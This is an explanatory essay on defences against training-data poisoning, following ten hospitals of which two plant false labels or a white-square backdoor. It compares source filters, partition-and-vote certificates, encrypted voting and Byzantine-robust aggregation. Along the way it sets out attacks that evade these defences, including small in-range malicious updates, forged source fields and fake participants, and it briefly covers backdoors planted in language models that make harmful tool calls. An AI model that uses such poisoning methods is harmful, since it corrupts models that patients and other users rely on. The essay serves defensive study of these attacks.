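The filter works only if the attacker can't forge the field used for grouping. Suppose the pooled database lets uploaders type in the hospital's name. H9 could then enter the names of all ten hospitals in turn, spreading its 5,000 false labels evenly across the groups. Removing any one group would remove about a tenth of the poison and a tenth of the good data, so the model would hardly improve. Or H9 could enter "H3" for all of its false labels. The model would then improve without H3's group, so the operator would drop an honest hospital, and H9 could do the same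 next month. Signatures prevent both attacks as long as each hospital keeps its key secret.

Even a genuine field can be the wrong one to group by. If the operator groups the scans by day of the week, each group will contain a similar share of the poison and the filter will find nothing. Grouping by hospital can be too coarse. If one labelling contractor altered the labels on 300 scans at each of H2, H9 and H10, grouping by the account that entered the label would isolate the 900 bad labels and keep the rest of the three hospitals' data. The operator may not know in advance which field matters, and trying many fields creates more chances to mistakenly drop honest data.

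### Why more data can't rescue a merged pool

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proved that no amount of data can fully make up for ignoring source labels, a result that experiments on small datasets could not establish. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A family of models is PAC-learnable if, given enough data, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the family's best model with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

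Merging scans without recording their sources can hide an attack. Suppose that a certain faint shadow always means a tumour and appears in 5% of honest scans. The eight honest hospitals have 500 such scans each, or 4,000 in total, all labelled "tumour". H9 and H10 each submit 2,000 scans with the same shadow, labelled "clear". The merged pool then has 4,000 scans with each label, and the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it misreads 5% of all future scans. Collecting ten times as much data from every hospital would still produce a tie, with 40,000 scans on each side. If each scan's source is recorded, however, the learner can use the fact that eight hospitals labelled the shadow "tumour" and two labelled it "clear".

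Konstantinov and colleagues turn this kind of attack into a theorem. Let α be the fraction of sources that are corrupted. For any learner that merges the sources before training, there is some distribution of data and some attack for which the error exceeds

α / (8(1 − α))

with probability above 1/20. For the hospitals α is 0.2, which gives about 3.1%. This holds even though some model in the family would make no errors at all, and it holds for any number of records. The attacker needs no access to the honest hospitals' data beyond being able to read it.

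The theorem concerns a worst case, so the hospitals' classifier won't necessarily have a 3.1% error. A merged pool might do well with easier data or a less skilled attacker, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

### The discrepancy filter

If the sources stay separate and fewer than half are corrupted, learning becomes possible again. Konstantinov and colleagues prove this with a filter that measures how far apart two sources are. They use the discrepancy, which is

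d(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = maxₕ |Lᵢ(h) − Lⱼ(h)|

Here h ranges over all the candidate models, and Lᵢ(h) is the average loss of model h on source i. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, Lᵢ(h) is the error rate. If the discrepancy is small, each candidate does about equally well on both sources, so it makes little difference which source the learner trains on.

Suppose H9 has flipped 2,000 of its 10,000 labels, and a model is wrong on 5% of H1's scans. On H9's scans, the model will disagree with about 5% of the 8,000 true labels and 95% of the 2,000 false ones. That makes 2,300 apparent errors, or 23%. The discrepancy between H1 and H9 is therefore at least 18 percentage points, and another model may show a larger gap.

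The filter has three steps:

1. Calculate the discrepancy between every pair of sources.
2. Keep each source whose discrepancy is below a threshold for at least half of the other sources.
3. Merge the sources that remain and train on them in the ordinary way.

The threshold is based on how much honest hospitals' results can differ by chance. Let s be the largest gap we expect, for any candidate model, between its average loss on one honest hospital's 10,000 scans and its true average loss. The average losses at two honest hospitals can then differ by at most 2s, so the threshold is 2s. A hospital passes if it is within 2s of at least five of the other nine. Each of the eight honest hospitals is within 2s of the other seven, so all eight pass.

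H9 may also pass, but only if it is close to at least five other hospitals. At least four of those five are honest, since H10 is the only other corrupted hospital. H9 is therefore within 2s of an honest hospital, which is itself within s of the truth, so the average loss on H9's data is within 3s of the true value for every candidate model. The attacker can't move the average loss further than that without the filter removing the data.

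### How much error remains

For k honest sources with m records each, Konstantinov and colleagues show that in many common settings the excess error is of order

1/√(km) + α/√m

The excess error is the trained model's error minus that of the best candidate. The expression leaves out constants and logarithms. Its left-hand term is the usual rate for learning from all the honest data together, and the other term is the error added by the attack. With k = 8, m = 10,000 and α = 0.2, the terms are about 0.0035 and 0.0020, for a total of about 0.0055. One honest hospital training alone would have an excess error of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. If nobody attacks, the formula gives the normal rate for 100,000 clean records. The learner doesn't need to know α in advance.

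Konstantinov and colleagues take this as encouragement for honest parties to share data even when some of the others are malicious, but sharing barely improves the guarantee for the hospitals. If we include the constants from the main theorem but still leave out logarithms, the figure for sharing becomes 2 × 0.0035 + 6 × 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.019, against 0.020 for one hospital alone. With three corrupted hospitals instead of two, it would be about 0.026, which is worse than the guarantee for staying out. These are upper bounds, so sharing may well do better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

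The researchers also proved this rate only for an attacker who controls a fixed set of hospitals. For an attacker who can see all the data before choosing which two hospitals to corrupt, they could prove only a weaker rate, with the fourth root of α in place of α. That gives about 0.0102 for the hospitals, slightly worse than training alone. They suspect that the fourth root comes from their method of proof and that the true rate is better.

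The 0.55% for separate sources and the 3.1% for a merged pool aren't comparable, because the 3.1% is a lower bound for the worst case with its constants included, while the 0.55% comes from an upper bound with its constants left out. We can still compare how they change with more data. If every hospital had 100 times as many scans, the 0.55% would fall to about 0.055%, while the 3.1% would stay the same.

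### What the guarantee depends on

The filter works only if corrupted sources are a minority. If five of the ten hospitals were corrupted and agreed with one another, the filter could not distinguish them from the honest five. An attacker who can register extra hospitals under false names could give the corrupted sources a majority.

Each source also needs plenty of records. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, for some distribution and some attack, any learner will have an error above α/(8m) with probability above 1/20, where α is the fraction of sources that are corrupted and m is the number of records per source. This lower bound is negligible for hospitals with 10,000 scans each. But for clinics with ten scans each, a fifth of the clinics being corrupted, it is 0.25%, even if a million clinics join. Extra clinics don't help because ten scans are too few to show whether a clinic is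 honest.

The family of candidate models can't be too flexible either. A large neural network could memorise H1's labels and get every one of H2's scans wrong. The discrepancy between two honest hospitals would then be close to its maximum of 1, and the filter couldn't distinguish them from H9. The theory therefore suits models that are simple relative to the number of records per source, which excludes many image classifiers.

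The threshold is lenient even for simple models. With ten hospitals, 10,000 scans each and 95% confidence, the researchers' formula for two-class problems gives a threshold of more than 7 percentage points. H9's backdoor changes 200 of its 10,000 scans, so it can change any model's error rate on H9's data by at most 2 points, and H9 would almost certainly pass. A change that small is harmless to average error but can still harm a patient whose scan has a white square.

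Finally, the theorem assumes that all honest sources draw their data from the same distribution, and real hospitals don't. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao that shows why this assumption matters. When honest sources see different kinds of input but agree on how to label them, a learner can still find a good model for each source, but it can't robustly learn one model for all of them.

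### Later results that relax the conditions

An operator with some trusted data can drop the minority condition. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) makes no assumption about how many sources are corrupted. It uses a trusted set to weight the sources in training. The hospitals would need verified scans, as they do for the stronger version of the IBM filter.

*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) describes a method that tolerates up to 40% hostile sources, with an excess error close to the best any method could achieve. For a given type of record, the method compares its frequency in each source with the median frequency across all sources, and removes sources that are too often far from the median. However, the guarantee needs many more than ten sources, and the paper gives a fast algorithm only for special cases, such as classifiers that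 decide by which interval a single number falls in.

*FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) allows honest sources to differ slightly from the population the model will serve. If they differ by at most η, the guaranteed error grows by an amount of order η. The proof requires η to be below about 3% even in the most favourable case, so it wouldn't cover a children's hospital among general ones. *FLEA* also adds two fairness measures to the discrepancy to catch tampering that would make a model treat groups of people differently. Later work on honest differences includes *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026).

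Searching through every candidate model is infeasible, so *FLEA* estimates the discrepancy by training one classifier per pair of sources, or 45 classifiers for ten hospitals. To compare H1 and H2, the program flips all of H2's labels, merges the two datasets and trains a classifier on the result. If the hospitals' data agree, the flipped labels contradict the unflipped ones and the classifier can do no better than chance. If it does much better, some model fits H1 and fails on H2, so the discrepancy is large.

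*FLEA* ranks the sources instead of applying a fixed threshold. For each of the ten hospitals, it would take the sixth-smallest of the distances to all ten, including the zero distance to itself, and keep the six hospitals with the lowest values. This always discards four hospitals, so it would remove two honest ones along with H9 and H10.

Iofinova and colleagues tested both filters on US census data from 51 state-level sources with up to 10,000 records each. They tampered with some sources, for example by flipping labels or shuffling people's recorded gender. The table shows the lowest average accuracy across these attacks, in per cent.

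| Corrupted sources | No filter | 2020 filter | *FLEA* | Clean sources only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 51 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 75.4 | 75.2 |
| 20 of 51 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| 25 of 51 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 74.0 | 75.1 |

The 2020 filter made no noticeable difference, even with as many records per source as the hospitals have. Iofinova and colleagues explain that it removes only sources it can confidently identify as manipulated, which requires a lot of data. *FLEA* did almost as well as training on the clean sources alone until nearly half the sources were corrupted. However, the tests used linear classifiers and attackers who altered whole sources, so the results don't show how *FLEA* would handle a deep network or 200 scans with a white square.

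## Can agreement between independent sources or models contain poison nobody has identified?

The filters above drop bad sources, but H9's 200 scans with a white square change its data too little to trigger them. Two other checks work without identifying the bad sources. Cross-site agreement accepts a record only if several independent sources contain it. Partition-and-vote trains a separate model on each part of the data and takes the models' majority vote, so poison in a few parts can change only a few votes.

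### Agreement between websites

For data crawled from the open web, NSA suggests that a developer could trust an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to plant the same pair on enough of them. Carlini and colleagues proposed this rule for crawls in which nobody reviews edits and an honest page can change completely between visits. They compared the problem to that of blockchains, which also need agreement among many parties when some may be hostile. They did not test the rule, and they left its details to future work because the details depend on how each training program processes the data it downloads.

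Under this rule, an attacker's cost depends on the number of websites required, not the number of images. In the experiment, 1,000 poisoned images were enough. If a developer requires five websites, the attacker needs five domains and can put all 1,000 images on each. Requiring 50 would cost the attacker more but would also discard more legitimate data.

A photograph that only its owner has published fails the test, even if the caption is accurate. Photographs of rare subjects are the most likely to fail, because few sites show them. The test would also reject all 100,000 of the hospitals' scans, because each scan comes from only one hospital. The hospitals could instead test the labels by having radiologists at two other hospitals read each scan, but that would triple the work and expose patients' scans to more people.

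Agreement among copies is also weak evidence. If 100 news sites reprint an agency photograph with the agency's false caption, the image-caption pair easily passes a consensus check, even though the caption has only one source. A lineage record could show that all 100 copies have the same origin, but most web pages don't have one. Elsewhere in the same guidance, NSA advises developers to remove duplicates and near-duplicates, which can skew training. A developer who follows both pieces of advice has to count the websites before deleting the copies.

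### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a vote that comes with a guarantee. The method works like this:

1. Hash each training record and use the result to assign it to one of k parts.
2. Train one model on each part, with no data from the others.
3. Give a new input to all k models and count their answers.
4. Return the most common answer. If there is a tie, return whichever class comes first in a fixed list.

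The hash depends only on the record, so adding poison can't move an honest record into a different part. Training also has to be repeatable, so the program sorts each part's records and fixes the random seed. A model trained on a part with no poison is then identical to the one that part would have produced without the attack.

Suppose there are 25 models, and 18 answer "tumour" and 7 answer "clear". Assume the worst, that one poisoned record gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on that part. Each poisoned part can then move one vote from "tumour" to "clear", which narrows the gap of 11 by two. With five poisoned parts the vote is 13 to 12, and "tumour" still wins. A sixth makes it 12 to 13. In general the answer survives r poisoned parts, where

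r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − b)/2⌋

Here n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, b is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 18 and 7 votes, r is 5 whether b is 0 or 1. The value of r is the input's certificate, and it differs from one scan to the next.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the calculation still works if the data are already poisoned. The hospitals see a vote of 18 to 7 and don't know which votes to trust. But if the attacker has tampered with at most five parts, undoing the tampering would change at most five votes, so clean models would have answered "tumour" too. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger doesn't fool models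 trained on clean data.

### The price in accuracy

Using more parts allows larger certificates, which can't exceed k/2, but gives each model less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of added or removed training images at which half the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

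| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | One model correct | Vote correct | Changes certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
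| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The method did well on digits because they can be learned from 20 or 50 examples. On photographs, it lost a lot of accuracy in exchange for protection against nine changes in 50,000 images, and using more parts reduced both accuracy and protection. An altered record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because its new version may hash to a different part. The 400 scans with white squares from H9 and H10 therefore count as 800 changes.

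Results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn the general look of the images from the whole dataset while using labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the original method by using each record to train several models. If a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the learner that needs the least data, so much further improvement may require better learning algorithms.

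The worst-case assumption can be improved on, because one false label rarely gives an attacker control of a whole model. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flipped labels it would take to change each model's answer, and then the fewest that could overturn the vote. On CIFAR-10, their method with ten parts certified up to 26.5% more flipped labels than the worst-case assumption did with 1,000 parts. The exact calculation applies to infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealisation, and covers only label changes.

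Ghitu and Wicker applied the vote to language models, which choose their output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They calculated how many training examples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful output. They certified tool calls, in which a model instructs other software to take an action such as transferring money, against changes to as much as 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with backdoor attacks, voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. However, every model has to run for each token, and Ghitu and Wicker describe the resulting delay as an open problem.

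Certificates based on random samples of the data can need even more models. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) used 10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

### One vote per hospital

A certificate that counts records gives the hospitals little protection, because H9 alone controls 10,000 of them. If a hash spread the pool over 25 parts, each part would get about 16 of the 400 scans with white squares. Those scans could poison every model, and a certificate that covers up to five poisoned parts would then give no protection.

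The hospitals can fix this by partitioning the data by source and training one model per hospital. H9 and H10 then have two votes between them, whether they poison 200 scans each, poison all 20,000 or make up their models' parameters. An answer is certified against any two hospitals if it wins by at least 8 to 2, since moving two votes leaves 6 to 4. When a tumour scan has a white square, the eight honest hospitals' models should answer "tumour" and the other two "clear", which is just enough to certify the answer. If one of the eight is also wrong, the vote is 7 to 3. The answer is still right, but the hospitals can't rule out that two bad votes decided it.

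As with the discrepancy filter, an attacker could gain influence by registering hospitals under false names. Six such registrations would raise the attacker's share from 2 of 10 votes to 8 of 16.

### Groups in federated learning

A participant with ten photographs on a phone can't train a useful model alone. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) therefore trains many shared models, each with a random group of participants. The finished models vote on the prediction for each input, not on the updates sent during training. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version that uses a hash of each participant's fixed user ID to assign that participant to exactly one group. A hostile participant can then spoil only one model, so the formula for r counts participants.

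Grouping gives each model more data but makes each bad participant more influential, as the hospitals' case shows:

- **Ten single-hospital models:** each learns from 10,000 scans. H9 and H10 control two of ten votes, so the right answer wins even if two of the eight honest models are wrong.
- **Five separate pairs:** each model learns from 20,000 scans. If H9 and H10 are in different pairs, they control two of five votes, and all three clean models have to be right.
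- **All 45 possible pairs:** H9 or H10 belongs to 17 pairs, so the right answer wins if no more than five of the 28 clean models are wrong. But each hospital has to help train nine models.

Cao and colleagues tested separate groups on MNIST, spreading the images evenly over 1,000 participants and 500 groups. With 100 hostile participants, the certified accuracy was 81%, meaning that 81% of test images would be classified correctly whatever those 100 did. When participants held different mixtures of digits, certified accuracy was at most 74%. A single model trained by plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero, because one hostile participant can send an update that changes the model arbitrarily.

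Without an attack, the single model was more accurate. Splitting the participants didn't have to mean more work for them, because a group's model converged in under 100 rounds while the single model needed about 1,000. The extra work comes later, when every prediction requires running all 500 models.

### Voting under encryption

A hospital's model can reveal something about its patients, so the hospitals may not want to show their models to one another. In Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022), in *SafeNet*, the models stay hidden, even from the servers that count the votes:

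1. Each owner sets aside a tenth of its data and trains a model on the rest.
2. It splits the model and the set-aside data into random-looking pieces and sends the pieces to different servers.
3. The servers run a secure multiparty computation, a protocol for calculating with the pieces without putting them back together. They test every model on all the set-aside data and exclude those below a chosen accuracy.
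4. For each new input, the servers calculate the remaining models' votes in the same way and return the winner.

Encryption alone does not stop poisoning. When Chaudhari and colleagues trained one model on the encrypted data of 20 owners, a single compromised owner planted a backdoor that worked every time. They report that their system, SafeNet, withstood attacks with up to nine of the 20 owners compromised. For one neural network, the encrypted part of training was 39 times faster than in an existing system, because the owners do the heavy computation on their own machines.

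Honest owners still gained from taking part. With ten owners, the vote raised accuracy from 71.7% for a single owner's model to 83.3% on pictures of clothing, and from 54.0% to 62.8% on CIFAR-10. If the owners' data differ too much, though, the individual models become weak, and the accuracy test may exclude an honest owner with unusual data. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest trying SafeNet first, since it uses few resources, and switching to another method if the vote is inaccurate.

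### A certified answer can be wrong

The certificate limits only how far an attacker can change the vote, so a certified vote can still be wrong. If all ten models label a tumour "clear", the vote is 10 to 0, and this wrong answer gets the highest possible certificate.

Chaudhari and colleagues have a separate theorem about accuracy. Suppose t of the m models are poisoned and each clean one errs at most a fraction p of the time. On average at least (m − t)(1 − p) models are right, and this is more than half of m when

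t < m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))

With ten hospitals and p = 5%, up to four could be compromised. But the theorem assumes that the clean models make their mistakes independently. If they do, and H9 and H10 always vote for the wrong answer, the vote is wrong on about 0.6% of scans. If the eight clean models all make their mistakes on the same scans, the vote is wrong on 5%, no better than a single clean model.

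Real models are only partly independent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that full independence is unattainable because models with overlapping training data acquire common biases, but its committees of dissimilar models made different enough mistakes for voting to help. An attacker can also exploit overlap. Suppose all ten hospitals start from the same downloaded image model and train only its last layers. A backdoor in that model could give the attacker control of all ten votes. Chaudhari and colleagues' guarantee for this arrangement assumes that nobody has tampered with the downloaded model.

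Attackers can also choose scans on which the honest models already disagree. If those models split 5 to 3 in favour of "tumour", H9 and H10 can force a tie. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) accepts that voting can't prevent every form of poisoning, and proposes tracing the culprits after deployment as an additional defence.

Even without an attacker, partition-and-vote can miss a rare disease that only one hospital treats. A model trained on everyone's scans could learn the disease from that hospital's examples, but when each hospital trains its own model, the other nine are trained without those examples and can outvote the tenth.

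## How does a server compare participants' updates and reject the suspicious ones?

Partition-and-vote leaves the hospitals with ten classifiers, each trained on a tenth of the scans. If they want one classifier trained on all the scans, which must stay where they are, a server has to combine ten updates in every round. It doesn't know which two are malicious, but it can compare the updates with one another. Robust aggregation rules combine updates while limiting the effect of a minority of arbitrary ones. Researchers call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing.

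### Why averaging fails

In one round, the honest hospitals, H1 to H8, send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter of the classifier. These average 1.0. H9 and H10 each send −9. The average of all ten is −1.0, so the parameter moves as far as the honest hospitals wanted, but in the opposite direction.

The server can avoid this in two simple ways. It can take the median, which is 0.95 because the middle two of the ten values are 0.9 and 1.0. Or it can drop the two lowest and two highest values and average the remaining six, which also gives 0.95.

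Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if a server averages updates, or combines them using any other fixed weights, a single attacker can set the result to any value. If the other nine updates add up to 9, H10 can bring the average to 0 by sending −9, or to −50 by sending −509. Giving H10 a weight of zero would prevent this, but the server would first have to know H10 is the attacker. The proof assumes that the attacker knows what the others sent. Without that knowledge, the attacker can't hit an exact value but can still do great damage by sending a very large number.

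### Median, trimmed mean, Krum and geometric median

The coordinate-wise median is the median of the participants' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, but the server drops the f highest and f lowest of the n participants' values and averages the remaining n − 2f, where f is the number of attackers it wants to withstand. Both rules need an honest majority, which ensures that the median lies within the range of the honest values.

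*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) showed that the trimmed mean's error is of the same order as the discrepancy filter's. No rule can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The median's error has an additional term of 1/m, where m is the number of records per participant, or 0.0001 for hospitals with 10,000 scans each. These rates depend on fairly strong assumptions about the noise in each parameter. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under weaker assumptions, the error of both the trimmed mean and the median can grow with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that is 1,000 times the error of the best possible method.

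Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates:

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of updates. Ten hospitals make 45 pairs.
2. Score each update by adding up its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. For ten hospitals and two attackers, that is six neighbours.
3. Use the update with the lowest score as the result of the round, and discard the rest.

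If the classifier had only the one parameter above, a hospital that sent 1.0 would score 0.08, and H9 would score about 492. H10 sent the same value as H9, but the score counts six neighbours, so H9's other five have to be honest hospitals. Counting only the nearest neighbours also prevents an attack that works when the server adds up the distances to everyone. In that attack, one attacker sends an extreme update that shifts the centre of the whole group, and another sends an update near the new centre and is chosen.

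Krum requires at least 2f + 3 participants to withstand f attackers, so ten hospitals can withstand up to three. Its guarantee also assumes that honest updates are random draws around the same true gradient and don't scatter too much. With ten hospitals and two attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient to be less than a sixth of that gradient's length. This condition becomes harder to satisfy as training goes on, because the gradient shrinks.

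Using one update out of ten wastes most of the hospitals' work, so a variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring ones. Another variant, Bulyan, applies Krum repeatedly to choose a set of updates and then takes a trimmed mean of them. It requires n to be at least 4f + 3, so it would need at least 11 hospitals to withstand two attackers.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Every update pulls on it equally hard, however far away it is. The ordinary average minimizes the total squared distance instead, so an update ten times as far away pulls ten times as hard. No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server approximates it by repeatedly taking a weighted average, each time giving less weight to the updates farther from the last result. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary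 median.

All four rules need to see the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server.

### Comparing updates with a trusted one

The server can also compare each update with one it has computed itself. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small, clean training set and trains on it in every round, as the participants do on their data. It then has its own update, g₀, and treats participant i's update, gᵢ, as follows:

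1. Measure the angle θᵢ between gᵢ and g₀.
2. Set the trust score Sᵢ to the cosine of the angle, or to zero if the cosine is negative.
3. Rescale gᵢ to the length of g₀, so that nobody gains influence by sending a long update.
4. Average the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

An update at 30° to the server's has a score of 0.87, and one at 60° has a score of 0.5. The server ignores any update at 90° or more.

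The comparison doesn't involve a vote, so it can work even if the attackers aren't a minority. In tests on six datasets, *FLTrust* produced models as good as those from plain averaging without an attack, even when a large fraction of the participants was malicious. Clean data is hard to get, however. The hospitals would need verified scans, as they do for the IBM filter, and the scans would have to represent the patients at every hospital. If they all came from adults, the update from a children's hospital might lie at a wide angle to the server's and count for little.

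### Updates that stay within the honest spread

If H9 and H10 each send 0.8 instead of −9, no distance test can reject their values and keep the identical value from an honest hospital. The median and the trimmed mean are both still 0.95, so these two rules limit the harm of sending −9 to that of sending 0.8, but they can't remove it. Krum does worse, because the extra low values change the scores and it now selects 0.9. The plain average is 0.96, closer to the honest result than any of the three.

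A loss of 0.05 only slows the parameter's rise while the honest hospitals agree that it should rise. The problem is worse late in training, when honest updates scatter around zero. If we subtract 1 from each honest value, they run from −0.2 to 0.2 and average 0, so the parameter is already where the honest hospitals want it. Two malicious values of −0.2 then give a median of −0.05. The parameter drifts down slightly each round until the honest updates are positive enough to cancel the drift, and then it stays in the wrong place. The same thing can happen to every other parameter at once.

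*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes of this kind could get past all the defences that existed at the time. With 20% of the participants corrupt, the attack cut a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by 50%. The same method could also plant backdoors without reducing accuracy.

Later results for the same attack vary a good deal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran it against 17 defences. The attack cut average accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the weak result on CIFAR-10 to a setting the attacker has to tune by hand for each dataset.

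Average accuracy can also fail to show the damage. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used heart-disease records from four real hospitals and had one of them send malicious updates that stayed within the spread of the honest hospitals' updates. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 0.3 points under plain averaging, 9.5 under the median and 8.6 under the geometric median, so the hospital would have been better off without either defence.

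### Honest hospitals that look like attackers

Suppose H8 is a children's hospital and sends 3.0 where it previously sent 1.2. The average of the honest updates rises to 1.225. But if H9 and H10 send −9, the median and the trimmed mean both stay at 0.95 despite H8's change. Krum would never select H8's update because it is too far from the others. If this happens in every round, the classifier learns little about children, and the server logs only that it discarded an outlier each time.

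Discounting updates that differ from the majority's can ruin a model even if nobody attacks. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which slightly more than half of the participants send +1 and the rest send −1. The average is close to 0, but the median, Krum and the geometric median all return +1. In the paper's experiments, some digits were much rarer than others in the training data, and participants held different digits. The experiments also included an attack in which five of 25 participants copied one honest participant's updates, so that the server gave that participant's data too much weight. The table shows test accuracy in per cent when participants' data differed.

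| Rule | No attackers | Five of 25 copy an honest participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 37.3 |
| Median | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 91.5 |

With no attackers, the models trained with Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. When participants had similar data, every rule in the table scored over 97% without an attack and over 90% with one. A server can't filter out copied updates individually because each is identical to an honest one.

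### The error that no rule can remove

Differences between honest participants' data limit how well any method can work. Suppose two of ten hospitals send updates that lower a parameter, two send updates that raise it, and the other six send updates in between. The server receives the same ten updates whether the first pair is honest and the second malicious, or the reverse. It has to return the same model in both cases, and that model can't be the best for both possible groups of honest hospitals.

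Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, express the limit, which goes back to Karimireddy and colleagues, as an error of order at least

(f/n) · G²

Here f/n is the fraction of attackers, and G² is the average squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average. The error is the squared length of the gradient remaining when training ends, which would be zero at the honest participants' optimum. For the parameter above, G² is 0.015 and f/n is 0.2, which gives an error of 0.003, or a remaining gradient of about 0.055. The two values of −0.2 left a gradient of 0.05. The close match is partly luck because the formula leaves out constants, but the formula does show the size of the effect.

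This version assumes that G² has an upper limit whatever the model's parameters are, which isn't true even of fitting a straight line by least squares. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let honest gradients differ more when the honest average is large. They bound the average squared distance by G² + B²‖∇L‖², where ∇L is the average honest gradient and B says how quickly the differences grow with it. They then prove that a method can offer a guarantee only if

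f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and that even then the excess loss can be as large as

(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If B is zero, the guarantee requires only an honest majority. For ten hospitals with two attackers, the middle factor is then 1/3. It rises to 1 when B² is 2. When B² reaches 3, the limit on f/n falls to one fifth, so two attackers among ten hospitals are already too many. These are worst cases, and real data may be kinder.

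An exception is a model with enough parameters to fit every honest participant's data at once, because all the honest gradients are zero at the same point. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the exact optimum despite the attackers, just as it can when heterogeneity is mild.

### Clipping, bucketing and mixing

Centred clipping limits how far each participant can pull the result without discarding anyone. The server starts from a guess v, such as the previous round's result, and calculates

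v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

where xᵢ is what participant i sent and τ is the greatest distance that counts in full. If v is 1.0 and τ is 0.2, each −9 counts as 0.8, and the result is 0.96. The children's hospital's 3.0 counts as 1.2, so it still pulls the parameter upwards in every round.

Clipping works best with momentum, in which participants send a running average of their gradients instead of the latest one. Each new average is β times the old average plus (1 − β) times the new gradient. Averaging over several rounds cancels some of the random noise but not a steady malicious push. With β = 0.9, independent noise shrinks to less than a quarter of its original size, which makes malicious updates much harder to hide. Averaging doesn't remove real differences between hospitals. In tests reported in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), clipping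 with momentum consistently outperformed the other rules, and clipping also did well in the table above.

Bucketing is meant to make the updates more alike before the server applies a rule such as the median or Krum. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in groups of s, and applies the rule to the group averages. This divides the variance among honest updates by s but can multiply the share of bad inputs by s. If the ten hospitals form five pairs, H9 and H10 may spoil two of the five averages. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that bucketing reduces the error of Krum and the geometric median to the lowest possible order, provided the share of bad groups stays below a quarter for Krum and below a half for the geometric median. With 20% attackers, the theorem covers pairs with the geometric median, but it covers Krum only without bucketing.

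*Fixing by Mixing* uses nearest-neighbour mixing instead of random grouping. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, and then applies one of the standard rules. In the example with two values of −9, the eight values nearest to each honest value are the eight honest ones, so every honest value becomes 1.0. The malicious values become about −1.54, and the median is exactly 1.0.

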